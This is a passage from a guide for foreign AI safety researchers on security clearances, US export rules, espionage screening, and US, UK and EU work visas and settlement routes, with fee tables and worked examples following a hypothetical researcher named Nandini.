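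The American system is more forgiving than the British one in two ways. An applicant who fails is entitled to a written explanation, as far as secrecy permits, and can ask for a review. Someone who leaves government for up to two years can regain access without a new investigation if the last one is less than five years old and nothing important has changed. The rule doesn't depend on where the person lived in the meantime, although time abroad may well raise new questions.

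### Jobs outside government that need a clearance

Private employers' staff need a clearance for classified work, just as officials do, because the requirement depends on the information they handle. Many of the clearest examples are at research organisations that work for governments.

In June 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for an Offensive Security Researcher to run controlled experiments on how attackers could use AI. Applicants had to be eligible for Developed Vetting (DV). The institute would not consider applications unless they included the candidate's current nationality, nationality at birth, town of birth and an account of where they had lived for the past ten years. It warns that its government partners can restrict a role because of a nationality the candidate has given up.

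The institute can be more flexible than AISI about residence, though. Many of its defence and security roles typically require five to ten years in the UK or a NATO country, so a Briton returning from San Francisco might qualify on residence straight away. Nandini's years in Michigan might count too, but her nationality and birthplace could still rule her out. Another post at the institute, building AI agents that protect old industrial control systems, requires only SC.

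In the United States, research contractors such as MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory do a lot of classified work, so many of their jobs require citizenship. RAND, a think tank that employs many AI policy researchers, also has some jobs that require a security clearance.

Frontier labs need cleared staff for a smaller group of jobs. Anthropic, for example, released a set of models for US national security agencies in 2025. An engineer who supports such a model inside a classified network needs a clearance, but the colleagues who trained it may not. Evaluators may need classified information to test whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, but not to measure whether it can deceive its user. Foreigners who specialise in nuclear or military risks will therefore run into this barrier often at a lab, while those who work on deception, interpretability or oversight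 rarely will.

### When showing someone a file counts as an export

US export law can restrict foreign staff even where nothing is classified. If an employer in the US shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign national, whether in a document, in conversation or on a screen, the law treats this as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). The employer needs a licence first if sending the technology to that country would require one.

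The export rules are more lenient than the clearance rules for some foreigners. Green card holders, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign under them. For everyone else, the Commerce Department looks at the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. When an employer petitions for an H-1B or an O-1A, it has to certify whether the worker will need an export licence, so a lab has to consider the question before the person starts.

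The rules for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, have already changed once. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to the list of controlled technology. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The controls don't cover published weights.

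That leaves no enforced rule specifically for weights, unless Commerce has since issued a replacement. Older controls still cover other things lab staff may handle, such as technical data for making advanced chips. The January 2025 rule was an interim final rule, which an agency can issue without asking for public comment first, so Commerce could issue another with little warning. A Chinese or Indian researcher on a work visa has more reason to watch for one than a Briton does, because export rules usually favour close allies.

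Employers generally can't use export law as a reason to hire only Americans. US law forbids most employers to reject citizens, recent green card holders, refugees or people with asylum because of their citizenship status, unless a law or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over export checks that placed extra demands on non-citizens. People on work visas have less protection. A lab can lawfully decline to sponsor them, but rejecting someone because of where they were born can still be illegal discrimination.

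### Do the labs screen by nationality?

Public evidence shows closer vetting at frontier labs but no blanket ban on any nationality. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies including Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage. Tighter screening could range from an extra reference check to quietly dropping Chinese applicants. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and rejected candidates are usually told only that someone else got the job.

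A lab can also put people off without screening them. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and later wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China accounted for about 40% of the decision. Yao already had the job and permission to work, so would not appear in a count of rejected applicants.

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work. *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration defended the designation in court in May by arguing that the military could not rely on Anthropic because the company might cut off its models at any time over its "ideological" views. That objection is about the company's leadership and would apply equally if every employee were American. It doesn't show whether the Pentagon's written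 filings also raised the nationality of Anthropic's staff. If they did, other labs with defence customers would have a commercial reason to hire fewer foreigners, even without a new rule.

### Is the espionage risk large enough to exclude people?

Security checks address a real risk. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied many confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while working on plans for a company in China. Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and the authorities can pressure relatives still living there.

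It is much harder to say how common such cases are. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States between 2000 and early 2023. Nearly half involved hacking, which a hiring rule would not prevent. The count covers every industry and leaves out undetected spies, so it doesn't show how likely a particular lab is to employ one.

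The Justice Department's China Initiative, a prosecution programme that ran from 2018 to 2022, also showed how easily a search for spies can go wrong. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), in *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, and many cases concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions and did not allege theft of secrets.

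The programme frightened many people it never charged. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Those who had thought about leaving may not leave, and few of the scientists surveyed worked on AI safety. But American AI research would lose a lot if scientists of Chinese descent did leave, since about as many of the leading AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China as in the United States.

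The case for excluding Chinese nationals is strongest where a single theft would be disastrous. One person who copied a frontier model's weights could hand over the result of years of work, so even a small chance matters. But few employees need to be able to copy weights. Most alignment researchers can train, query and examine a model through internal tools that don't let them download it. A lab can limit bulk access to a small group, require two people to approve any copy and watch for unusual transfers.

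Ding's case supports that approach. According to prosecutors, Ding uploaded files to a personal account for roughly a year before Google noticed, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to hide Ding's trip to China. Better monitoring could have caught the uploads much earlier, and it would work just as well against an American who was stealing for money. A ban on Chinese staff would have kept Ding out, but it would also have excluded every Chinese researcher who would have made the lab's models safer.

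## How does a foreigner get and keep permission to work in the United States?

Most foreigners in American AI safety jobs start on a temporary permission and try to get a green card before it runs out. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), an agency within DHS, decides nearly all the applications. These are the main temporary routes:

| Route | Who applies | How long it lasts | Approximate government fees | If the job ends |
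|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | The student, with the university's endorsement | 12 months, plus 24 in science and technology | $470 per application | The graduate may spend 90 days unemployed in total, or 150 with the extension |
| H-1B | The employer | Up to three years at a time, usually six in all | $3,600 | The worker has up to 60 days to find a new employer, change status or leave |
| O-1A | The employer or a US agent | Up to three years, then renewable without limit | $1,700 | Up to 60 days |
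| L-1 | The employer | Five years for specialists, seven for managers | $2,500 | Up to 60 days, and no other employer can take over the visa |

The fees for the last three are what a large company pays, excluding legal fees. For about $3,000 more, USCIS responds to an H-1B, O-1A or L-1 petition within 15 working days instead of taking months. People who lose their jobs can stay for up to 60 days, or until their permission to stay expires if that is sooner, but they can't work in the meantime.

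### Working after a US degree

Optional Practical Training (OPT) is the easiest route for anyone who already studies in the US, because it has no annual limit and no employer has to petition. Students can apply from 90 days before they finish their program until 60 days after, but they can't start work until USCIS approves the application.

For the 24-month extension, the employer also has to sign a training plan and use E-Verify, the government's online system for checking that staff are allowed to work. The degree has to be on a government list of science and technology subjects. Computer science is on the list, but many public policy degrees aren't. A graduate in AI policy may therefore have one year to find a longer-term visa, while Nandini, the Indian computer scientist from the earlier sections, has three.

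OPT may soon be much harder to use. Few graduates could afford the $70,000 fee that DHS proposed in October 2026. *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that DHS also finalised a plan in the summer to limit student stays to four years. American doctorates often take five or six years, so many doctoral students will need an extension to graduate.

### How the H-1B works

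The H-1B visa is for jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific subject. Machine learning research easily meets that requirement. An operations or generalist role at a safety nonprofit often doesn't, because people with many different degrees could do it.

Congress allows 65,000 new H-1Bs a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university. For jobs under this limit, the process follows a fixed calendar:

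1. In March, the employer registers the candidate online.
2. If there are too many candidates, USCIS holds a draw.
3. From April to June, employers file full petitions for the candidates USCIS selected.
4. On 1 October, the new H-1B workers can start.

USCIS filled the latest H-1B quota by 17 July 2026 and will not hold a second draw, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff. The next draw is in March 2027, so a company that makes someone an offer in December 2026 can't employ them on a new H-1B under the quota until October 2027. A graduate whose OPT expires before then can usually keep working if the company has already petitioned to change their status.

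Cap-exempt employers can file at any time of year, but some face other restrictions. In January 2026 the governor of Texas barred the state's public universities from sponsoring H-1B workers without written permission from the Texas Workforce Commission, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

Once USCIS has counted a worker against the limit, that worker can usually change employers for the rest of the six years without entering the draw again, and can start the new job as soon as the new employer files its petition. Someone who has worked only for cap-exempt employers has never been counted and must enter the draw to move to a company. A researcher who starts at a lab can therefore move to a university and back fairly easily, but one who starts at a university may not be able to move to a lab.

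### What are the chances in the H-1B draw?

Until 2025, every candidate in the draw had the same chance. DHS (2025) replaced this with a weighted draw, which USCIS first used in March 2026. The Labor Department sets four wage levels for each occupation and area, from entry-level (I) to fully experienced (IV). USCIS enters a candidate once if the offered salary reaches level I, twice for level II, three times for level III and four times for level IV.

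DHS estimated the chances from past averages of 320,711 candidates and 94,900 petitions a year. About 28% of the petitions were at level I, 55% at level II, 12% at level III and 5% at level IV. If candidates had the same mix, they would average 1.94 entries each, or about 622,000 in all. Dividing 94,900 by 622,000 gives a chance of roughly 15% per entry. DHS multiplied its unrounded figure, 15.29%, by the number of entries at each level. Under the old system, every candidate's chance was 29.59%.

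Multiplying like this exaggerates the advantage of a high salary, because USCIS removes a candidate's other entries once it has drawn one. DHS also simulated the draw to correct for this. The simulation gave 10,099 fewer visas a year to level I and 3,230 more to level IV than a random draw. The last two columns below use those results and assume that the candidate's wage level and the competition stay the same:

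| Wage level | Entries | One draw, simple estimate | One draw, from the simulation | Three draws, from the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (entry-level) | 1 | 15% | 17% | 43% |
| II | 2 | 31% | 31% | 67% |
| III | 3 | 46% | 43% | 81% |
| IV (senior) | 4 | 61% | 52% | 89% |

On the simple estimate, the chances over three draws would be 39% for an entry-level hire and 94% for a senior one. The real chances are higher for people with an American master's degree or doctorate, because if USCIS doesn't select them for the 65,000 places, it considers them for the other 20,000.

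Far fewer people entered the first weighted draw than DHS had assumed. Employers submitted 211,600 registrations, down 38.5% from the year before. Fragomen, an immigration law firm, noted that USCIS had not released enough data to calculate the selection rate. In the previous draw, USCIS selected 120,141 registrations, according to WSM Immigration, another law firm. If it selected as many in 2026, the overall chance of selection rose from 35% to 57%. With the old mix of salaries, an entry-level hire would then have about a 37% chance and a senior hire about 84%. Their chances of being selected at least once in three such draws would be about 75% and more than 99%.

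"Entry-level" here refers to the salary. The $350,000 minimum in Anthropic's alignment notice would almost certainly reach level IV in San Francisco, even for someone just out of a doctorate. A think tank that is subject to the limit and pays a junior researcher close to the legal minimum would have to register them at level I. Some commenters told DHS that wages are a poor measure of skill. DHS replied that wages reflect how the market values a worker, and it refused to make exceptions for particular occupations or employers, so a candidate gets no extra entries for doing safety work.

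Time on OPT matters as much as salary. If Nandini graduates in December 2026 and starts OPT in January, employers could enter her in the 2027, 2028 and 2029 draws. A classmate with a policy degree might get only one draw.

Candidates with several offers also have reason to be careful about who registers them. If two employers register the same person at different wage levels, USCIS uses the lower level. A second registration from a small nonprofit could cut a lab candidate's entries from four to one.

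### The $100,000 fee

The White House has tried to add two separate six-figure fees to the H-1B. The first, Trump's $100,000 fee, has changed status several times:

- **19 September 2025:** Trump issued the proclamation, to last for a year. As the Congressional Research Service's *New H-1B Fee and Other Recent H-1B Developments* (2025) explains, he relied on the president's power to restrict who enters the country.
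- **20 October 2025:** USCIS clarified that the fee was mainly for workers outside the US without a valid H-1B visa. It also applied if USCIS refused to change the status of someone already in the country.
- **23 December 2025:** Judge Beryl Howell in Washington ruled that the fee was lawful, as Fortune (2025) reported, in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce.
- **8 June 2026:** Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts struck it down in a separate case brought by 20 states. The fee came back temporarily while the government asked an appeals court to suspend the ruling.
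- **24 July 2026:** The appeals court in Boston refused, which blocked the fee again across the country.
- **September 2026:** Trump extended the fee into September 2027, although the government still could not collect it.

Judge Howell treated the payment as a condition of entry, which a president has broad power to set, while Judge Sorokin treated it as a tax, which needs authority from Congress. Sorokin also found that the agencies should have asked for public comment first. The appeals court in Boston has so far decided only that the government had not shown that it was likely to win (Barnes & Thornburg, *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision*, 2026). Democratic presidents appointed all three judges on that panel (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026), and the Supreme Court could see the matter differently.

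The Washington case also went to appeal. At a hearing in March 2026, two of the judges seemed uneasy with the government's argument that courts can't review the proclamation at all, according to Law360's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States*.

The block lasts while the Boston appeal continues, unless a higher court lifts it. Employers have acted on it. For example, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *$100K H-1B Fee No Longer in Effect at This Time* (2026) told staff that petitions could proceed as before the proclamation. But DHS has said it will collect the payment again if the courts allow it, so an employer hiring from abroad should check for a new ruling just before filing.

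### The proposed $103,265 fee

In August 2026 DHS proposed a second fee, this time under its power to charge for immigration services. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would add $103,265 to every H-1B petition subject to the annual limit, including those for people already in the US. DHS reached that figure by dividing $8.8 billion in immigration-system costs by 85,000 petitions. Most of the money would pay for things unrelated to the worker's case, such as immigration courts.

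This fee was still a proposal when public comments closed on 24 September 2026, and DHS can't charge it without publishing a final rule. If DHS publishes one in time, the fee would first apply to petitions filed in 2027, according to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm. Employers would pay only after USCIS had selected their candidate, according to Cozen O'Connor's *DHS Proposes New $103,265 Fee for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026), so entering the draw would remain cheap.

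### Do cap-exempt employers have to pay?

Legal summaries seem to disagree about whether universities and research nonprofits have to pay, partly because they date from different months and partly because they describe different fees. In September 2025, the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether the $100,000 fee covered these employers. The October guidance based the fee on the worker's location and did not exempt any type of employer, so universities did have to pay for recruits from abroad. The proposed $103,265 fee would not apply to cap-exempt employers. Brown University (2026) told its staff that it would not have to pay, but warned that the fee would affect recent graduates who join companies.

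If the courts restored the first fee and DHS finalised the second, employers would owe the following:

| Hire | $100,000 fee | $103,265 fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate in the US who joins a company | No | Yes | $103,265 |
| Recruit abroad who joins a company | Yes | Yes | $203,265 |
| Graduate in the US who joins a cap-exempt employer | No | No | $0 |
| Recruit abroad who joins a cap-exempt employer | Yes | No | $100,000 |
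| H-1B worker, already counted, who changes companies | No | No | $0 |
| H-1B worker who leaves a cap-exempt employer for a company for the first time | No | Yes | $103,265 |

The first four rows are for a hire who has never held an H-1B. The "no" for people already in the US also applies only if USCIS agrees to change or extend their status there.

Frontier labs could afford the second fee much more easily than most employers. Spread over six years, it comes to about $17,200 a year, which is 5% of a $350,000 salary but 13% of $133,000, the median pay of H-1B workers in fiscal 2025. But Bo Cooper, a lawyer at Fragomen, told McKenzie that an employer could pay the fee and then lose the worker to another company, and that the proposal doesn't provide for refunds if USCIS denies the petition.

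The fee would probably also improve the odds in the draw for candidates whose employers were still willing to pay it, because fewer employers would enter. The O-1A and cap-exempt jobs would matter more to other candidates, since neither requires the new fee.

### The O-1A for researchers with a strong record

The O-1A avoids both the draw and the six-figure fees, but the test is much harder. The candidate has to be among the small percentage at the very top of their field. They can show this with a major international prize or with at least three of these eight kinds of evidence:

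- lesser national or international awards
- membership of associations that require outstanding achievement
- articles about the candidate in major media or professional publications
- judging other people's work, including peer review
- original contributions of major significance
- scholarly articles
- an essential role at a distinguished organisation
- a high salary

Meeting three criteria is not always enough, because USCIS then considers whether the evidence as a whole shows extraordinary ability. A recent computer science PhD graduate may have published papers and reviewed for conferences, but a third kind of evidence is usually harder to find. An offer from a frontier lab can help, because the salary may count as high for the field. With an offer from a small nonprofit, the same researcher might need well-known results or an award instead.

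Researchers can't petition for an O-1A themselves, and preparing the evidence often costs several thousand dollars in lawyers' fees. Changing jobs is slower than on an H-1B, because the worker has to wait until USCIS approves the new employer's petition. An O-1A worker's spouse can live in the US but needs separate permission to work.

### Transferring from a foreign office

A company can use an L-1 visa to move someone to the US if they have worked abroad for it, or for another company in the same corporate group, for at least one continuous year out of the last three. The employee must be a manager or executive, or have specialised knowledge of the company's products or methods. An engineer who has spent a year in a lab's London office building its internal evaluation system could qualify, but skills that would be equally useful at any lab might not be enough.

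The L-1 has no lottery, and neither H-1B fee applies to it, so a year working in an employer's foreign office may be the most reliable way to move to San Francisco for someone who loses the H-1B lottery. An L-1 worker's spouse can also work for any employer without applying for a permit.

The main disadvantage is that the worker can use the visa only within that corporate group. A researcher who wanted to leave would need another employer to get them a different visa, possibly through the next H-1B lottery. Time on an L-1 also counts towards the H-1B's six-year limit.

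Citizens of five countries have alternatives to the H-1B lottery. Australians can use the E-3, and Chileans and Singaporeans can use the H-1B1, for the same kinds of graduate jobs. These visas have their own annual caps, which applicants rarely reach. Canadians and Mexicans can use TN status for professions listed in the North American trade agreement. The list includes engineers and university teachers but not "AI safety researcher", so an AI safety job has to fit one of the listed professions.

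### Which green card to apply for

These are the employment-based categories that matter most in AI safety:

| Category | Who files | Test |
|---|---|---|
| EB-1A, extraordinary ability | The researcher | A major prize, or at least three of ten kinds of evidence and proof of sustained acclaim |
| EB-1B, outstanding researcher | The employer | International recognition, three years of research or teaching, and an offer of a permanent research job |
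| EB-1C, multinational manager | The employer | At least a year as a manager or executive in the company's foreign office |
| EB-2, national interest waiver | The researcher | An advanced degree or exceptional ability, and work of national importance |
| EB-2, standard | The employer | A job that needs an advanced degree, with no qualified American available |
| EB-3 | The employer | Usually a job that needs a bachelor's degree, with no qualified American available |

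The standard EB-2 and the EB-3 are slow because the employer first has to advertise the job and persuade the Labor Department that no qualified American wants it. This stage usually takes more than a year and can take two. The employer has to pay for it, and if it has recently laid off people in the same occupation, it has extra obligations to them.

The national interest waiver removes the need for both the advertising and an employer. Applicants must show that their work has substantial merit and national importance, that they are well placed to advance it, and that the US would benefit from waiving the usual requirements. AI safety researchers can make a good case for national importance, since the government treats AI as a matter of national security. They are more likely to fail to show that they are well placed to advance the work, especially if they have published little.

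In every category, the next stage is an immigrant petition, which costs $715 plus a surcharge of up to $600. USCIS also offers its fast service for these petitions, with a limit of 45 working days for national interest waivers and multinational managers. The applicant then waits for a place under the annual limits and makes the final application, which costs $1,440 if made from inside the US.

Losing the job has very different consequences depending on the stage:

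- **Before USCIS approves the immigrant petition:** a worker whose employer filed for them usually has to start again with a new employer.
- **After approval:** the worker keeps their place in the queue, but a new employer normally has to file a new petition.
- **Once the final application has been pending in the US for 180 days:** the worker can move to a similar job without losing it.

People who filed for themselves keep their petition if they lose their job, provided they still intend to work in the same field. But the petition alone doesn't let them stay or work in the US, so they need a temporary visa while they wait.

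An approved petition can also let an H-1B worker stay beyond the usual six years. If only the quotas are holding up the green card, the worker can renew for up to three years at a time. L-1 workers have no equivalent, so those facing a long wait often try to switch to an H-1B.

### The May 2026 memo on applying from inside the country

Someone already living in the US can usually make the final green card application to USCIS without leaving the country, through a process called adjustment of status. Everyone else applies for an immigrant visa at an American consulate abroad.

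USCIS took a harder line on adjustment of status in a memo issued on 21 May 2026. The law gives officials some room to do this because adjustment is discretionary, so they can refuse an applicant who meets every formal requirement. The government later softened its position, and opponents of the memo went to court.

While an application is pending in the US, the applicant can get a work permit that isn't tied to an employer and, after 180 days, the right to move to a similar job. Someone who has to apply at a consulate gets neither. They also have to leave the country at the end of the process, and if the consulate delays or refuses the visa, they may be unable to return to their job.

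Anyone about to apply should therefore ask an immigration lawyer how USCIS is treating cases like theirs that month. It is also safer to keep a valid H-1B or L-1 while the application is pending. Both visas allow holders to seek a green card openly, and a worker whose application fails can generally keep working until the visa runs out. A student who applies directly from OPT has less protection, because student status is meant for people who will eventually go home.

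### Why country of birth matters

The US issues about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for workers' spouses and children. People born in any one country can normally get no more than 7% of them. In each of the three main categories, that is roughly 2,800 a year per country, whether the country is India, with 1.4 billion people, or Iceland, with 400,000. People born in India or China can get more only when applicants from other countries leave some unused.

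In January 2026 the government was issuing green cards to people who had joined the queue by approximately these dates:

| Category | Born in India | Born in mainland China | Born in most other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | Early 2023 | Early 2023 | No queue |
| EB-2 | Mid-2013 | September 2021 | Spring 2024 |

The dates show how long the people at the front had waited. Someone who joins the Indian EB-2 queue now will probably wait far longer than 13 years, because several hundred thousand people are ahead of them and only a few thousand in the queue get green cards in a typical year.

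The category therefore matters more to Nandini than almost anything else. She could spend most of her career on temporary visas with an EB-2 petition, while with an EB-1A she might wait several years. It makes sense for her to file for EB-2 early, because she could keep her priority date, which sets her place in the queue, if she later qualified for EB-1. A Brazilian with the same publications would face no queue in EB-1 and a fairly short one in EB-2.

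If Nandini married someone born in Brazil, the couple could use Brazil's quota and avoid the wait for people born in India. A Canadian passport wouldn't shorten her wait, but it would let her work in the US on TN status.

### Who the travel bans affect

Travel bans usually depend on citizenship. By January 2026 Trump had fully or partly banned new visas for citizens of 39 countries. Iranians were under a full ban, so an Iranian researcher abroad could not get an H-1B or O-1A work visa even with a job offer and an approved petition. A partial ban on Nigerians stopped new student and immigrant visas but left the H-1B and O-1A open.

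The bans had exceptions for green card holders, people who already had valid visas, and dual citizens travelling on the passport of an unlisted country. But they made foreign travel risky for many researchers already in the US. Someone whose visa had expired could often stay and work legally, but would need a new visa to return from a trip abroad.

In January 2026 USCIS extended a hold on applications to cover people from all 39 countries, including those born there who had since become citizens of another country. The hold could delay OPT, a change to H-1B status or a green card, even for someone who stayed in the US. An Iranian-born Canadian could therefore enter the US on a Canadian passport, but USCIS would not decide their case.

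The State Department separately stopped issuing immigrant visas to citizens of 75 countries in January 2026. The list included Brazil, Pakistan and Russia, but not India or China. This made the May memo much more serious for a Brazilian researcher in California, because a consulate could not have issued the green card visa during the pause.

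## How do the routes into the UK, the EU and Canada compare?

The main work visas for the UK, the EU and Canada have no lottery like the H-1B's, and a researcher with a job offer can often get a decision within weeks. The UK has many more AI safety jobs than the EU or Canada, but it charges far more upfront and plans, from 2027, to make lower-paid researchers wait ten years for permanent residence.

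### The Skilled Worker visa

The Skilled Worker visa is the closest British equivalent to the H-1B, but it has no annual limit. The job has to be on the government's list of eligible occupations, and the employer needs a licence from the Home Office, the interior ministry. According to the government's *Skilled Worker visa* guide, the salary must be at least £41,700 or the "going rate" for the occupation, whichever is higher. Some applicants, such as recent graduates, can qualify with a salary of £33,400.

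Frontier labs easily meet these minimums, but a small nonprofit might not. It may also lack a licence, which costs a charity £611 and usually takes about eight weeks to get. Paying junior staff enough should become easier from spring 2027, when the government will base going rates on the 25th percentile of pay in each occupation instead of the median, as Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe's 'most pro-business migration system'* reported in October 2026.

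The Skilled Worker visa is tied to the job, so a worker who changes employer may need new sponsorship and another visa before starting, according to *Skilled Worker Visa UK*, a guide by the law firm DavidsonMorris. People who lose their jobs usually have 60 days to find another sponsor or leave, the same as on an H-1B. In the October budget, the government promised to work towards giving the most highly skilled workers up to six months, but it hasn't set a date.

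### The Global Talent visa

The UK's Global Talent visa requires no job offer, sponsor or minimum salary. Holders can change employers, work for several at once or start a nonprofit without asking the Home Office.

Applicants have to be leaders or potential leaders in research, digital technology or the arts. Winners of certain major prizes can apply for the visa directly, but everyone else first needs an endorsement from an approved body. Researchers can get one in four ways:

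- a job offer for a senior post, such as professor or head of a research group
- an individual fellowship on an approved list
- a grant from an approved funder that supports their work
- peer review by a national academy

The grant route is much easier than the word "leader" suggests. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global Talent visa* describes it as open to people whose name or job title appears in a successful grant application, so a postdoc can qualify through a professor's grant. The employer must also be an approved research organisation. The May 2026 *UKRI list of approved research organisations* includes every British university, the Alan Turing Institute and ARIA, a government research funder. In August the government added more than 100 companies, including AstraZeneca, according to Capital Law's *Global Talent Visa Update*. Someone joining a safety nonprofit would need to check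 whether both the nonprofit and its funder qualify.

Engineers with few publications can try the digital technology route instead. They submit recommendation letters and evidence such as influential open-source software, and the endorsing body judges whether they show exceptional talent or only exceptional promise.

Applicants on the fast-track research routes usually receive an endorsement within 14 working days, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering. The visa decision then normally takes three weeks for people outside the UK and eight weeks for those already there.

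### The High Potential Individual visa

This visa is for people who have graduated from a leading foreign university in the past five years. They don't need a job offer or a sponsor, and they can work for almost any employer. The government publishes a separate list of universities for each year, based on international rankings, and the university must have been on the list when it awarded the degree.

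The list covered roughly the world's top 100 universities in 2026, and the government promised in the October budget to extend it to 150. Centuro Global's *UK Earned Settlement is No Longer Automatic in 2026* puts the annual cap at 8,000 applications, which the government says it will raise in proportion.

The visa lasts two years, or three for someone with a doctorate, and the holder can't renew it. Time on the visa doesn't count towards permanent residence, as Atlys' *UK visa* notes, but it does count as residence for security vetting. If Nandini's university in Michigan is on the list, she could spend three years at a London nonprofit that has no sponsor licence, and AISI's careers page suggests she could then apply for SC clearance. But when she switched to another visa, none of those three years would count towards permanent residence.

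### How long until permanent residence?

On 5 December 2026, the old waiting periods for indefinite leave to remain (also called "settlement") still applied. According to *Earned Settlement*, from the immigration lawyers' association ILPA, these are five years on a Skilled Worker visa and three for many people on a Global Talent visa. People endorsed for exceptional promise in digital technology wait five years.

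These periods are about to change. On 2 November the government announced that the standard wait would double to ten years, with shorter waits for high earners (Home Office's *Home Secretary unveils new rules for migrants settling in the UK*, 2026). It planned to publish the first new rules in December and start them in January 2027, according to Right to Remain's *Making sense of the government's earned settlement plans* (2026). For researchers, the new periods would be:

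| Wait | Who qualifies |
|---|---|
| Three years | People earning more than £125,000, or in the "highest talent group" |
| Five years | People who earned at least £50,271 in three of the previous five years |
| Ten years | Most others |

Everyone applying for settlement will also need a clean criminal record, good English, no debt to the government and a record of National Insurance contributions (a tax on earnings). The rules depend on the date of application, so they will affect researchers already in the UK.

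People on Global Talent visas will probably keep their three-year wait for settlement, but Salmon (2026), in *How earned settlement will affect UK research*, points out that the government hasn't defined the highest talent group. The government was waiting for a review by its Migration Advisory Committee. The committee published that review on 17 November and found that the visa was largely meeting its objectives, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance*. It suggested only small changes, which makes a much longer wait less likely.

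The Global Talent visa has no salary requirement, but some independent safety researchers who live on small grants could still earn less than the proposed £12,571 minimum income for settlement in the UK. The committee found that between 8% and 21% of the Global Talent holders who got their visas in 2022/23 earned less than that in their second year.

Salmon expects many postdocs to earn less than £50,271, so those on Skilled Worker visas would have to wait ten years to settle. A partner who arrives with the researcher can settle at the same time, but one who joins later has to complete the same number of years first.

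### What would Nandini pay?

Suppose Nandini accepts a technical job at AISI for £80,000 a year and applies from the United States for a five-year visa. The fees below date from April 2026. UK Visas and Immigration's *UK visa fees* (2014, updated 2026) lists a newer schedule from 8 October, so she should check each amount before applying.

| Upfront cost for five years | Skilled Worker | Global Talent |
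|---|---|---|
| Visa and endorsement | £1,618 | £766 |
| Health charge, at £1,035 a year | £5,175 | £5,175 |
| **Nandini's total** | **£6,793** | **£5,941** |
| Certificate of sponsorship | £525 | None |
| Immigration Skills Charge, at £1,320 a year | £6,600 | None |
| **Employer's total** | **£7,125** | **£0** |
| **Combined total** | **£13,918** | **£5,941** |

The health charge gives her access to the National Health Service. The skills charge is a tax on sponsoring foreign workers. NHS Employers' *Skilled Worker Route* lists the £1,320 rate. Small employers and charities pay less, and some research occupations are exempt. The employer can't pass the skills charge on to the worker.

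Most of what Nandini has to pay herself is the health charge, which is due upfront for the whole visa. Some employers help with immigration costs. The University of Oxford's *Global Talent visa costs*, for example, describes a loan scheme for visa and settlement fees. On a Skilled Worker visa, she also has to show savings of £1,270, unless AISI agrees to support her for the first month.

Settlement costs another £3,226, according to Forsters' *Upcoming changes to Home Office fees from 8 April 2026* (2026). If she arrives in January 2027 and fees stay the same, her own costs under the planned rules would be:

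| Visa and job | Earliest settlement | Total cost to Nandini |
|---|---|---|
| Global Talent, in the highest talent group | January 2030 | £7,097 |
| Global Talent, outside that group, on £80,000 | January 2032 | £9,167 |
| Skilled Worker at AISI, on £80,000 | January 2032 | £10,019 |
| Skilled Worker as a postdoc, on £45,000 | January 2037 | £17,059 |

The first row assumes that she applies for a three-year visa, so she pays only three years of the health charge. The last row includes a five-year renewal, which adds £1,865 in fees and £5,175 for the health charge. As a postdoc she would pay about £7,000 more than at AISI and wait five years longer, on a much lower salary. If she can get a Global Talent endorsement, it is almost always a better choice than a Skilled Worker visa, even when the employer offers to sponsor her.

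Even ten years is short compared with the wait she would face in the United States, where she would be in the green card queue for people born in India. The UK has no quotas by country of birth.

### Free movement and the EU Blue Card

Citizens of the 27 EU countries can live and work in any of them without a visa or a sponsor, so a Portuguese engineer can start a job in Paris without waiting for immigration approval. Some countries require them to register if they stay longer than three months. After five years of continuous residence, they gain a permanent right to stay. Spouses of any nationality can join them and work. Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland have similar arrangements with the EU.

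Brexit ended British citizens' right to live and work throughout the EU, although they can still do so in Ireland. Irish citizens can live and work in the UK as well as the EU, so they can work in both London and Brussels without a visa.

Other foreigners often use the Blue Card, a residence permit that every EU country except Denmark and Ireland issues. Under the 2021 EU directive, applicants need an offer of a job lasting at least six months and either a degree or, for some technology jobs, three years of relevant experience. Each country sets a minimum salary between 1 and 1.6 times the national average. In Germany the 2026 minimum is €50,700, or about €45,900 for recent graduates and shortage occupations, which include many computing jobs.

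A Blue Card holder becomes less dependent on their employer over time. During the first year, a country can check a new job before letting the holder move to it. After that, it can only require the holder to report the change. The holder can also move to another participating country after a year, but has to apply for a new card there.

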